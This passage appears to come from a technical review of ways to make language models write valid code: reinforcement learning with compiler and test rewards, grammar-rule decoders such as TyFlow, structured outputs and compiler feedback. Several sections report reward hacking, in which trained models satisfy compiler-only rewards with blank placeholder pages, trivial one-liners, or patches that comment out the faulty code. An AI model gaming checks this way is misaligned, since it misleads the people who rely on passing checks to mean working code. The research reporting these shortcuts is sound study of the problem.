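p(x) = a(x) × b(x) / Z, where Z = Σ a(x) × b(x).

Z, the original compile rate, is 0.56, so the target multiplies the probability of every program that compiles by about 1.8 and gives the rest zero probability. Retrying until a program compiles produces the same distribution, but an ordinary filter does not, because it ignores each token's chance of leading to a valid program. "Compiles" here means only that Python accepts the syntax.

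Retrying was too slow for the intended use, code completion, because it has to finish a whole function before checking it. Korbak and colleagues instead trained a network to approximate the target, using a method called KL-DPG:

1. A sampling model, which starts as a copy of the original, writes a program x.
2. The compiler checks x. If x fails, training ignores it.
3. If x compiles, the software makes it more probable in the network being trained. The size of the change is proportional to a(x)/q(x), where q(x) is the sampling model's probability for x.
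4. Whenever the trained network is closer to the target than the sampling model is, a copy of it becomes the new sampling model.

The ratio in step 3 keeps valid programs in the same proportions as in the original model. If the sampling model generates a program twice as often as the original did, each copy counts half as much.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase its average reward, has no such correction. In the earlier example, a network writes program A with probability 0.6, program B with 0.3 and something invalid with 0.1, so the target is two thirds A and one third B. With a reward of 1 for compiling, every mixture of A and B gets a perfect score, including always writing A. When Korbak and colleagues used this reward, the compile rate rose quickly, but most of the functions became one-liners.

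They also tried a(x) × b(x) as the reward, but this didn't keep the model close to the original. In the example, A would earn 0.6 and B 0.3, so the best strategy is to write only A. The real model did much the same, reaching a 100% compile rate as it concentrated on a single short program.

KL-DPG raised the compile rate steadily, preserved the variety of the original model's output and made the functions only slightly shorter. It was the only one of the three methods to do this while consistently moving the model towards the target. Two standard measures of diversity were misleading for the one-liners, apparently because short functions leave less room for repetition, so program length is worth tracking along with the compile rate.

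Many current methods penalize the network for drifting from the original model. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) explains why variety can still shrink. KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, and maximizing the penalized reward amounts to minimizing the divergence in the direction that allows omissions. For a network that always writes A, the divergence from the target in this direction is only ln 1.5, or about 0.41. In the direction that KL-DPG uses, it is infinite, because the target includes B and the network never writes it.

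Kruszewski and colleagues built a method that can work anywhere between these two extremes and tested it on proofs in Lean, a language whose checker verifies mathematical proofs. Settings close to ordinary reinforcement learning had the highest success rate on a single attempt, while those close to KL-DPG solved the most problems within 256 attempts. A generator that can retry may therefore benefit from training that preserves more variety in its output.

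### How a compiler reward works

Most of the recent studies described here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. One round works like this:

1. The model writes a group of programs for one prompt, often eight.
2. A compiler, a type checker or a set of tests checks each program.
3. The software turns each result into a reward R.
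4. It computes each program's advantage, (R − group mean) / group standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of programs with a positive advantage more probable and those of the others less probable.

Suppose a program gets a reward of 1 if it compiles and 0 if it fails, and six of eight programs compile. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each program that compiled has an advantage of 0.58 and each failure has −1.73. If all eight compile or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The method also gives every token in a failed program the same advantage, even if a single bracket caused the failure.

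### Programs that compile and do nothing

A reward for compiling says nothing about the task. The function `area` would earn full marks with `return 0;` as its body.

*BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of shortcut in Qwen2.5-3B, which was trained to write web pages with React, a JavaScript library. With rewards only from the compiler and a linter (a program that flags suspicious code), the compile rate rose to about 74%, but the model had learned to write a header and a few labelled inputs followed by repeated or placeholder text, which produced a blank page. The gains in quality returned when the reward included a score from a language model that read the code and judged whether it did the task.

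Code repair offers even easier shortcuts, because deleting a faulty line can remove the error. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-Coder-30B to fix compilation failures from a company's internal build system. A reward based only on compilation can score a patch that comments out the faulty code or returns a fixed value as highly as a real repair. With this reward, the compile rate jumped early in training and then dropped, while the share of correct repairs stayed flat or fell slightly.

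No tests were available, so Li and colleagues had another language model compare each patch that compiled with the developer's own repair. Their layered reward gave 0 for a patch that didn't compile, 0.5 for one that compiled but wasn't equivalent, and 1 for one that was. A stricter version gave 1 for an equivalent repair and 0 for everything else. These are the results on 400 held-out failures, after training from the same intermediate model:

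| Reward | Compiled | Compiled and judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (0 or 1) | 84.3% | 47.5% |
| Layered (0, 0.5 or 1) | 86.3% | 48.0% |
| Layered, with a score for each step | 89.8% | 53.0% |

The original model repaired 38.5% correctly. The middle level accounts for only two more correct repairs out of 400, though Li and colleagues argue that it is important for stable training. Scoring each step, such as reading a file or making an edit, added another 20 correct repairs and reduced the average number of steps per repair from 23.5 to 17.0.

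### Partial credit

If a model rarely succeeds, many groups contain only failures, and a yes-or-no reward can't rank them. Partial credit gives training something to compare.

One form of reward increases with each stage the output passes. *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B to rewrite programs in six languages to run faster. The reward was −0.05 if the answer contained no usable code, 0 if the code didn't compile, 0.05 if it crashed and 0.10 if it gave a wrong result. A correct program received at least 0.15, and more if it was fast.

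The size of each step in the reward matters. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a Python program 0.2 if it parses, rising to 0.4 if it runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints anything, and the remaining 0.4 depends on the tests passed. A program that prints one arbitrary number could earn 0.6 without passing a test. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) describes a reward with 0.5 for code that parses, 1.0 for passing every test, and a separate component that penalizes trivial solutions.

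Another form rewards a reduction in the number of compiler messages. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes a reward for agents that edit code in steps. Leaving out its terms for the safety of an edit and for finding the right piece of code, the reward for one step is

r = w × (messages before − messages after).

With w = 0.5, an edit that reduces the messages from five to two gets a reward of 1.5. Over a session, the rewards total w times the difference between the first and last counts, so an agent can't increase its total by repeatedly breaking and fixing the same line. It could still do so by deleting the code that caused the messages. Zhang recommends this reward only as a supplement to a reward for completing the task, and reports no training results.

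Training can also penalize the specific part of the program that caused the error. Yang and colleagues penalized each line that the compiler flagged, and gave the three lines on either side 75%, 50% and 25% of that penalty. Combined with similar penalties from the linter and the judging model, these penalties raised the compile rate above 80% by step 40 of training. GRPO with the same overall rewards but no line penalties reached that rate at about step 90. Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference could be chance.

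In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) modified SynCode's grammar filter to flag individual illegal tokens during training, and used the flags as part of the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B on robot-control programs, with further rewards from a linter and a simulator. On 80 test tasks, the number of programs with Python errors fell from 77 to 11. Of the 69 programs that reached the simulator, 28 broke its physical rules, 27 ran but didn't complete the task, and 14 succeeded.

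The study didn't test the parts of the reward separately, so it's unclear how much the grammar signal contributed. Using a larger model would also have helped more than the training did. The 7-billion-parameter version, without this training, had five Python errors and solved 30 tasks.

### Rewarding programs that pass tests

A program has to compile before it can pass a test, so a test-based reward also teaches validity. If the tests are good, it is harder to satisfy with a trivial program than a compiler reward is. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends using results from running the code as the main reward wherever they are available. It recommends other signals, such as similarity to a reference solution, only as a supplement.

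Jing and colleagues compared several rewards on 306 test tasks, training a separate copy of the model with each:

| Reward | Correct | Didn't compile or run |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 34 | 225 |
| Speed only | 116 | 97 |
| Tests only | 153 | 60 |
| Partial credit, tests and speed | 167 | 90 |

(A separate count in the paper gives 266 compile failures before training and 131 with the full reward. Both figures are 41 higher, probably because that count includes wrong results.)

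The yes-or-no test reward left the fewest programs that didn't compile or run, even though it gave no credit for compiling. At the original success rate of 11%, all eight programs in a group would fail about 39% of the time if every task were equally hard, and more often if difficulty varied. Evidently, enough groups still contained a success for the model to learn from. Partial credit seemed to help when combined with the speed reward, since removing it from the full version lowered the number of correct programs from 167 to 121. Each of these results again comes from a single training run.

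The model may have learned the format of this benchmark more than the rules of the six languages. Jing and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to code that matched the required format and compiled. On a second benchmark with a different setup, training hardly changed the share of correct programs.

### Losing validity again

Further training can undo what a model has learned. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the compile rate reached about 84% with a method called PURE, then fell towards 61% after step 70. They suspect the cause is PURE's way of combining step rewards, which has no upper limit. With the strict reward in the study by Li and colleagues, the compile rate fell from 87.8% to 84.3%. The last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, is therefore not always the best one.

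A learned rule can also disappear for reasons that nobody can reconstruct. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, repeated an evaluation of Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of it trained with GRPO. One had received rewards from tests, and the other from a language model that judged its code. The first evaluation had collected 32 answers to each of 421 Python problems. The second collected 128, or 53,888 per checkpoint. These are the answers that Python couldn't parse:

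| Model | First run | Second run | Number in second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.39% | 0.40% | 216 |
| Trained with tests | 0.42% | 63.04% | 33,972 |
| Trained with a judge | 0.42% | 66.90% | 36,051 |

Extra or mismatched closing brackets, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`, caused about 98% of the trained models' failures, compared with 12% of the original model's few failures.

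Fetanat doesn't propose a cause. Because failure rates were low in the first run, GRPO alone can't explain the second run's results. Possible explanations include damaged model files, a fault in loading them, and a change in the tokenizer or prompt template. The original study kept no checksums that could show whether the files were the same. Fetanat did rule out answers being cut off at the length limit, because those would have too few closing brackets.

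The judging model's approvals barely revealed the problem. It approved 60.6% of the invalid answers from the judge-trained model, and the share of problems with at least one approved answer in 32 attempts fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%. Running a parser on every new checkpoint and on the deployed system takes little compute and can catch such a failure. A grammar filter would have blocked the extra brackets, but it could also have hidden the damage to the model.

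### What training costs

Training with the full reward took Jing and colleagues 597 GPU-hours, or about three days on eight Nvidia A800 processors. The system had to check about 56,500 programs, from 1,413 training tasks with eight programs per task and five passes through the data. Smaller models need less hardware, and each run by Yang and colleagues fitted on a single A100.

The checker has to work reliably at this scale. In the repair study, compilation queues, containers that failed to start and compilers that ran out of memory could make a good patch look like a failure. Li and colleagues excluded attempts affected by these problems from training and limited the number of compilations running at once. In preliminary runs, switching off any one of these safeguards often caused training to collapse or become unstable.

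A change in the language can make retraining necessary. When TypeScript 6.0 made strict checking the default, developers using a handwritten filter could have edited the affected rules. A model rewarded under the old defaults may keep writing code that fails under the new ones, and even after retraining it, developers would have to measure its compile rate again.

Training also can't guarantee that any given program is valid. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that fine-tuning never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero. The fine-tuned model can therefore still write any invalid program that the original model could, however unlikely that program becomes.

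Kim and colleagues also prove that a network sometimes cannot exactly match the target used by Korbak and colleagues. For example, a model might write a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, with a checker that accepts only correct solutions. The target then contains only solvable puzzles, so to match it exactly, a network would have to determine whether a puzzle has a solution before it finished writing the puzzle. Unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, no network that computes each token in a practical amount of time can do this for every puzzle.

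### What training gains

A trained model needs no checker while it generates code, so the learned rules don't slow it down as the TypeScript type filter does. The model also doesn't have to avoid language features that a filter's author left out. A compiler used for the reward would accept a call to `isPalindrome` before its declaration, because it checks the whole file.

Reinforcement learning has the greatest advantage for rules that are hard to test on an unfinished program, such as Rust's, because it can use the existing compiler as it is. It also works for any other property that software can check in a finished program, such as whether a web page renders without an error or a robot program stays within a simulator's physical limits.

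## Generating construction steps instead of text

Training can make invalid programs rare, but a network that writes text can still produce one. Some researchers therefore have the network choose a series of steps that build a program, and software limits each choice to steps that the language's rules allow. The network still has to learn which valid program fits the request.

### An expression as a sequence of rules

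Take the expression `width * height` from the `area` function. As text, it might be three tokens: `width`, ` *` and ` height`. A small grammar for it needs two rules:

- Expr → Expr `*` Expr
- Expr → Name

Starting from a single Expr, the generator expands the leftmost unfinished part at each step, as Maddison and Tarlow's tree model did.

| Step | Choice | Program so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expr → Expr `*` Expr | Expr `*` Expr |
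| 2 | Expr → Name | Name `*` Expr |
| 3 | `width` | `width *` Expr |
| 4 | Expr → Name | `width *` Name |
| 5 | `height` | `width * height` |

When the leftmost unfinished part is an Expr, the software offers only the two rules for Expr. Every step therefore leaves a tree that follows the grammar, and once every part is finished, the software can print the tree as text with valid syntax. It doesn't have to match the model's tokens to the language's symbols, the task that makes grammar filters so complicated.

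The output is guaranteed to be grammatical only if the software enforces the rules. If the rules are only extra tokens in the vocabulary, the network could still pick a rule for a statement where an expression belongs. If the software also applies the restriction during training, the network learns probabilities over valid choices only. There are then no ungrammatical programs to discard, so enforcing the grammar does not distort those probabilities.

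These rules, like a grammar filter, don't cover names or types, so step 5 could also produce `depth`. Splitting Expr into NumberExpr and TextExpr would separate two types, but the software has to keep a list of declared variables to handle names.

### Syntax-tree decoders

*A Syntactic Neural Model for General-Purpose Code Generation* (Yin and Neubig, 2017) uses this approach for Python. At each step, its recurrent network either applies a grammar rule or fills in a name or value, which it can copy from the request. The network also receives information about the step that created the branch it is expanding.

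They tested it on 66 cards from the game Hearthstone, each written as a Python class, and on 1,805 lines of code from the web framework Django. A program counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

| System | Output | Hearthstone | Django |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation network | Text | 1.5% | 45.1% |
| Latent Predictor Network | Text | 4.5% | 62.3% |
| Seq2Tree, adapted for rare words | Tree, no built-in grammar | 13.6% | 39.4% |
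| Yin and Neubig | Grammar rules | 16.2% | 71.6% |

Seq2Tree has to learn the grammar from examples, and 21.2% of its Hearthstone trees and 10.9% of its Django trees were ungrammatical. It also took more than 300 steps per Hearthstone card. The rule-based network took about 170, because one rule can add several parts of the tree at once.

Removing syntax errors doesn't explain the whole gain. The translation network's accuracy didn't improve significantly when Yin and Neubig picked the best grammatical program from its top five. Their own system also needed copying, without which its accuracy on Django fell to 32.3%. Even with copying, 30% of the Django failures they examined came from not copying a variable name into the right place, a mistake a grammar can't prevent.

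*Generative Code Modeling with Graphs* (Brockschmidt, Allamanis and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that fills in a missing expression in a C# file, using the code on both sides of the gap. The network chooses variables only from a list of those in scope. To build `i - j`, it applies the subtraction rule, then for each operand chooses "variable" and picks one from the list.

As the tree grows, the software adds links from each part to its parent, its neighbours and the previous use of the same variable. The network passes information along these links before each choice. It learns what to pass on, whereas Neural Attribute Machines relied on handwritten rules.

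These are the results for four ways of writing the expression, all with the same method of reading the surrounding code:

| Method | Well typed | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 40.9% | 27.1% |
| Tree, information from parents only | 49.3% | 26.8% |
| Tree, modelled on Yin and Neubig | 84.9% | 50.5% |
| Tree with all the links | 86.4% | 52.3% |

All three tree methods used the same grammar and the same list of variables, yet the simplest one matched the reference no more often than the text method. The improvement over the text method came from better information about the partial program. Most of the remaining type errors came from a placeholder for values outside the network's vocabulary. Excluding those errors, the full version had a type error rate of 4%. On projects that were not in the training data, its exact match rate fell to 38.8%.

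### TyFlow: building a program and its type proof together

*TyFLow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to types. It starts from the objection, mentioned earlier, that filtering doesn't teach a model how types work. The paper illustrates this objection with a Java function that should return the first odd number in a list. The list holds `Integer` objects, but the function returns a plain `int`, so Java converts the object automatically.

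CodeT5, a small code model, gave the right expression a low probability and used an undeclared variable instead. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model hadn't learned the conversion. Type-constrained decoding blocked the undeclared variable, but the model then generated another wrong expression that was well typed.

A type checker uses rules such as "if f is a function from type A to type B, and a has type A, then f(a) has type B". TyFlow runs these rules in reverse. To build a program of type B, the model can choose the function-call rule, which creates two smaller goals: a function from A to B and an argument of type A. In TypeScript notation, their example is a function that returns its input, applied to `true`:

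| Step | Goal | Model's choice | Program so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A program of any type | Function call | `□(□)` |
| 2 | A function from A to B | Function definition | `((□: A) => □)(□)` |
| 3 | A value of type B, with one parameter of type A in scope | Variable; name `x`, type boolean | `((x: boolean) => x)(□)` |
| 4 | A boolean | `true` | `((x: boolean) => x)(true)` |

The type A appears in both goals from step 1, so when the model chooses boolean for A in step 3, the software applies that choice to the argument too, and step 4 must produce a boolean. Making the unknowns agree in this way is called unification. The completed steps form both a program and a proof that it is well typed.

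Each rule, name and type in the series of construction steps becomes a token for the language model. The model's encoder reads the request once and the current goal at every step. The goal lists the variables in scope with their types, so the model doesn't have to search earlier code for them. The decoder uses the request, the goal and the earlier steps to choose the next token. To produce training data, a type checker works out the proof for each existing program, and the software converts the proof into steps.

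Huang and colleagues prove that every program TyFlow finishes is well typed and that every well-typed program can be reached by some series of steps, so TyFlow is sound and complete with respect to the typing rules it receives. It may still fail to finish a program, because the model can choose a rule that leaves an impossible goal, such as finding a boolean variable when none is in scope. The software then drops that attempt and continues with others it is building in parallel.

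### What TyFlow's experiments show

Huang and colleagues tested TyFlow on SuFu, a functional language designed for program optimization, and on a subset of Java. The SuFu dataset had 290 programs, 58 of them for testing. The models were CodeT5, with 220 million parameters, and Google's T5Gemma2, with 2 billion.

| Language and model | Didn't compile: text | TyFlow | First answer correct: text | TyFlow | Correct within ten: text | TyFlow |
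|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuFu, CodeT5 | 83.1% | 0% | 24.1% | 37.9% | 32.8% | 46.6% |
| SuFu, T5Gemma2 | 61.2% | 0% | 29.3% | 43.1% | 37.9% | 50.0% |
| Java, CodeT5 | 38.5% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 11.9% | 20.9% | 28.4% |
| Java, T5Gemma2 | 15.2% | 3.1% | 17.9% | 23.2% | 35.8% | 40.3% |

The remaining Java failures broke rules that TyFlow's version of the type system leaves out, such as the ban on unreachable code. The test sets are small, and CodeT5's gain in correct first answers on Java is about one task.

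Discarding CodeT5's invalid programs and trying again raised its first-answer score on SuFu from 24.1% to 31.0%, still below TyFlow's 37.9%. It made no difference on Java. Huang and colleagues treat this as a test of filtering during decoding too, arguing that both methods only remove invalid programs. But the two methods can make different valid programs more likely, so it remains unknown how TyFlow compares with a type filter.

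Another experiment casts doubt on how much the model learned about types. With all of TyFlow's checks switched off, 74.3% of CodeT5's SuFu programs didn't compile, and its first-answer score was 24.1%, the same as when it generated text. Rejecting steps of the wrong kind raised the score to 27.6%. Rejecting steps that broke a typing rule raised it to 37.9% and eliminated the compile failures. Showing the model the current goal didn't raise the first-answer score further, but it raised the share of tasks solved within ten answers from 43.1% to 46.6%, a difference of two tasks.

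Most of the gain in first answers therefore came from rejecting invalid steps, much as a filter does. The format may still make rejection more effective, since TyFlow solved four more SuFu tasks on the first answer than CodeT5 did with retries.

Huang and colleagues also had CodeT5 write the type proof as a separate sequence before or after the program. On SuFu, 64.3% of the programs still didn't compile when the proof came first, and 56.7% didn't when it came last. The output averaged 752 tokens, compared with 410 for TyFlow. On Java, writing the proof first worked almost as well as TyFlow, with the same first-answer score and 26.9% of tasks solved within ten answers.

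### Models that already know the syntax

In *Grammar-Based Code Representation*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether grammar rules still help when a model rarely makes syntax errors. They further trained two pretrained models on about 10 billion tokens of Python, once as text and once as rule sequences. The text versions made fewer than three syntax errors on the HumanEval and MBPP tasks, but rules still raised DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B's HumanEval score from 43.9% to 63.4% and Qwen2.5 1.5B's from 50.6% to 63.4%. The gains on MBPP were 6.9 and 4.5 percentage points.

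Liang and colleagues think that rules make small but important differences easier to notice. In one of their examples, adding a pair of brackets to a program changes two tokens of text but requires six changes to the rule sequence. Across pairs of faulty and corrected programs, the average number of changes was 14.3 for text and 27.4 for rule sequences. But rule sequences are also much longer than text, so length alone could account for most of that increase.

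The advantage was smaller in *GramTrans* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a later study by an overlapping team that trained DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B on about 4 million requests paired with answers. The model scored 66.4% on HumanEval when generating text and 69.3% when generating rules, a gain of 2.9 points, compared with 19.5 in the earlier study. The two studies used different kinds of training, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

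### Longer sequences and new training

In the same study, rule sequences were 1.7 to 2 times as long as text, which makes generation slower and leaves less room in the model's context. Zhang and colleagues suspected that models benefit from a format that is easy to parse, and that such a format could be shorter. They rearranged the code so that the next symbol is enough to identify the grammar rule. In a small test language, for example, `width * height` becomes `* width height`. Where no existing symbol identifies the rule, their software adds a marker. They also tried a version that resolves only the most immediate ambiguities.

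| Format | Length relative to text | StarCoder 1B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100% | 62.2% | 65.2% | 63.4% |
| Rule sequence | 172–205% | 65.4% | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Partly rearranged | 104–105% | 65.8% | 68.3% | 67.3% |
| Fully rearranged | 120–122% | 66.4% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

The scores are averages over HumanEval, MBPP and stricter versions of both. Partial rearrangement beat rule sequences with every model and added only 4% to 5% to the length. But the model again outputs a string, which can contain syntax errors, so guaranteeing valid syntax would still require a grammar filter.

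Adding more structure can also make predictions worse. Bouayad (2026), in *Weave of Formal Thought*, inserted grammar symbols into Python text and trained StarCoder2-3B on the result. With every symbol included, the model predicted the code less accurately than after training on plain text, with a loss of about 0.82 per text token compared with 0.77. When the model learned to keep only the useful symbols, the loss fell to 0.66. Bouayad has not yet tested whether the generated programs work.

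A model that generates construction steps also makes poorer use of what it learned from text. Liang and colleagues added about 1,200 rules to each model's vocabulary, and the models had to learn these from converted code. Conversion requires a parser, which can fail on truncated files or code mixed with explanations. Half-edited or broken code is hard to represent for the same reason, which is a serious drawback for tools that complete or repair programs.

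Training takes a lot of compute even for small models. Each of Zhang and colleagues' runs took five to six days on a server with eight GPUs, and the largest model they could train with their resources had 1.5 billion parameters. TyFlow would also need changes to work with most current language models, because they have no separate encoder to re-encode the goal at each step.

TyFlow needs typing rules for each language and a type checker that can output its proofs. The Java subset leaves out features such as lambda expressions (short unnamed functions) and covers about 78% of the programs in the original benchmark. The TypeScript filter by Mündler and colleagues has similar gaps, but a developer can add a feature to it without retraining the model. In TyFlow, each new typing rule adds a token that the model has not been trained on.

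None of these studies shows the approach working at the scale of current frontier models. The largest model tested on generating programs in a new format was TyFlow's, with 2 billion parameters. Liang and colleagues analysed programs from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but that model wrote them as ordinary text.

TyFlow raised the share of correct first answers on SuFu by 13.8 points for both CodeT5 (220 million parameters) and T5Gemma2 (2 billion). On SuFu, for which little training code exists, CodeT5 with TyFlow also beat T5Gemma2 writing plain text, 37.9% to 29.3%. On Java, T5Gemma2 writing plain text did better than CodeT5 with TyFlow, 17.9% to 11.9%.

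## Combining training, filtering and compiler feedback

A system can combine training and filtering. Training makes invalid output rarer, so the filter has less to correct, and the filter blocks the mistakes that remain. A system can also show the model the compiler's error messages and ask for a new version, which requires neither training nor access to token probabilities.

### Training and filtering in commercial services

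OpenAI's Structured Outputs, launched in August 2024, makes a model's answer match a developer's JSON schema. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives separate figures for training and filtering. After OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o to understand complicated schemas, 93% of the model's outputs matched the schema on OpenAI's own benchmark. Adding a filter raised this to 100%. The older GPT-4-0613 scored below 40%, but it differed from the new model in many other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of schema training alone.

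The training also limits how much filtering can distort the model's output. The distortion is at most the share of output that would otherwise be invalid, which is 7% for the trained model and over 60% for the older one.

The filter works like the grammar filters described earlier. The service converts each schema into a context-free grammar and stores the result for later requests. In 2024, the conversion took under 10 seconds for a typical schema and up to a minute for a complex one. OpenAI chose grammars over finite-state machines because a schema can refer to itself. For example, an element of a web page can contain other elements, nested to any depth.

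OpenAI listed several limits:

- The service supports only part of the JSON Schema standard.
- The model can refuse an unsafe request, in which case the reply contains a refusal instead of the data.
- The output can reach the token limit before the JSON is complete.
- If the model calls several functions at once, the calls may not match their schemas.
- The values can be wrong even when their format is right.

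Current services use the same approach. OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, a guide whose examples use GPT-5.6, promises that developers don't need to validate or retry badly formatted responses, but it also tells them to handle refusals and incomplete output and says that some schema features are unavailable. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, with a beta label dated November 2025, describes a similar feature in public beta for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The current version guarantees that responses match the schema "through constrained decoding". Anthropic's *Strict tool use* says that a filter can also control the data Claude sends to software tools, again for only part of JSON Schema.

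Because the provider runs the filter, customers don't need the model's token probabilities. But these filters enforce JSON schemas, not the rules of a programming language. If a coding agent sends a tool a file name and new code, the schema can require both to be text, but the code can still contain any kind of programming error.

*Decode-Time Grammars* quantifies this difference by adding up log₂ of the number of allowed tokens at each step. A token that the schema fixes adds 0 bits, while a token in an unconstrained stretch adds nearly log₂ of the vocabulary size, or about 17 bits with Llama 3's vocabulary. In a JSON object that contains a program, nearly all the bits come from the program.

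Developers can get some control over code by having the model describe the code's structure as data. OpenAI suggests this for HTML, using a schema that allows six types of element, each with a label, attributes and a list of nested elements. The developer's software then turns the model's output into a web page. As with the syntax-tree decoders in the previous section, the output always has a legal structure, but rules about names and types need further checks.

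### Training a model to fit its filter

A developer can train a model to avoid the language features that a filter doesn't support. Biagiola and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B, which had both usually done better without the TypeScript type filter. They trained each model on the tasks for which the filter's type checker had rejected all ten programs the model had written without the filter. For Qwen, these were the 40 HumanEval tasks mentioned earlier and 94 of the 390 MBPP tasks.

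They used GRPO with groups of eight programs. A program received a reward of 1 if the filter's checker accepted it and 0 otherwise, whether or not it solved the task. To limit side effects, they trained only a small set of added weights and penalized drift from the original model.

After training, the checker accepted 92% of the unfiltered HumanEval programs, up from 72%, and 88% of those for MBPP, up from 73%. These are the shares of programs that passed the tests at temperature 0.1:

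| Model and tasks | Filtered, before | Filtered, after | Unfiltered, before | Unfiltered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 32.0% | 32.1% | 35.7% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 44.9% | 46.6% | 50.4% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 72.3% | 77.6% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 70.1% | 76.3% | 79.5% | 80.1% |

Training helped Qwen work with the filter, but the original model without a filter still did better. On HumanEval, the share of Qwen's filtered programs that hit a time or token limit fell from 3.5% to 0.4%, and Biagiola and colleagues report that filter crashes fell by about 3 percentage points. Together, these changes could account for the whole 5.3-point gain.

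For Gemma, the gap on HumanEval closed mainly because the unfiltered model got worse. Biagiola and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which favours programs that satisfy the checker even if they are wrong.

The evaluation also favors the method, because the test included the training tasks. A gain of 5.3 points on HumanEval is about eight tasks, so all of it could have come from the 40 that Qwen trained on. The study doesn't show how well the learned behavior transfers to unfamiliar tasks.

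Training also fits the model to one version of the filter. If a developer later updates the filter to support functions declared further down the file, the model may still avoid them unnecessarily.

### Training with the filter switched on

Biagiola and colleagues trained on unfiltered programs. *GrammarRL* (September 2026) instead keeps the filter on while the model generates its training examples. This makes every example valid, so training can focus on teaching the model to choose a good output from among the valid ones.

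For each input, the filtered model generates three random outputs. A fourth comes from beam search, which develops several likely outputs in parallel and returns the most probable. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each output y for input x in two ways, this time without the filter:

- direct score = ln P(y | x) / number of tokens in y
- reverse score = ln P(x | y) / number of tokens in x

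The direct score is high if the original model assigns the output a high probability. The reverse score is high if the model could reconstruct the input from the output. The software scales the two scores to a similar range and weights them equally. Neither the scoring nor the training that follows requires correct answers from people. Training makes an output more probable if its reward is above the average reward of the other three outputs, and less probable if it is below.

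The earlier library example shows why scoring without the filter matters. With the filter, the model called `sumSquares` 90% of the time, although without it the model gives `reduce` a higher probability. If we count only the tokens in the function name, the direct score is ln 0.1 = −2.30 for `reduce` and (ln 0.9 + ln 0.01)/2 = −2.36 for `sumSquares`. The correct function, `reduce`, scores only slightly higher because averaging over two tokens softens the penalty for the unlikely token `Squares`. The reverse score should separate them better, since a call to `sumSquares` makes a request for a plain sum less likely.

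*GrammarRL* tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks: translating English into glosses (written labels for signs in a sign language), classifying scientific abstracts, and finding names in text. Across all models and tasks, training raised the average score by 9.8 points over an untrained model with the same filter. These are the scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, out of 100:

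| Task | Filter only | Filter and beam search | GrammarRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-language glosses | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Classification | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Finding names | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

Both scores are necessary. Training the same model on the reverse score alone lowered its result for finding names to 59.7, well below the untrained model's.

With the smallest model, *GrammarRL* also compared its method, which generates one candidate per request, with corrections that generate ten, including sequential Monte Carlo. The method scored far higher on glosses (55.4 against 34.6 for the best of these corrections), about the same on names, and lower on classification (40.0 against 44.2).

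These results may not carry over to code, which *GrammarRL* leaves for future work. The reverse score could be a weak guide there, because the model could easily reconstruct the original request even from a sorting function with a small bug. Training also has to start again whenever the grammar changes, so the method suits a fixed language better than a service that receives a new schema with every request.

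### Letting the model read the compiler's errors

A system can also compile the finished program and, if compilation fails, send the code and the error message back to the model. Coding agents commonly work this way. Unlike plain retrying, this gives the model information about the error and lets it keep the parts that work.

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, measured the effect of adding only a compiler. They gave 16 open models 699 tasks in C from Rosetta Code, a public collection of programming problems. In the baseline, each model had one attempt. With feedback, it had up to five, and each new prompt contained its last program and the messages from the compiler, gcc. The share of programs that compiled rose by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. These are five of the results:

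| Model | One attempt | With compiler feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.9% | 38.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.0% | 97.4% |
| Code Llama 7B | 48.2% | 78.8% |
| Phi-4 14B | 84.7% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.0% | 99.9% |

By the third attempt, all but the two smallest models had produced at least 92% of the programs they would eventually get to compile.

The largest gain probably has little to do with the rules of C, because Qwen 3 4B's first answers may often have contained no usable program. Between its first and second attempts, Qwen changed an average of 338 lines and kept almost none of its original text, whereas Llama 3.3 changed about eight. Kjellberg and colleagues found that models sometimes returned only a description, or code in another language such as Python.

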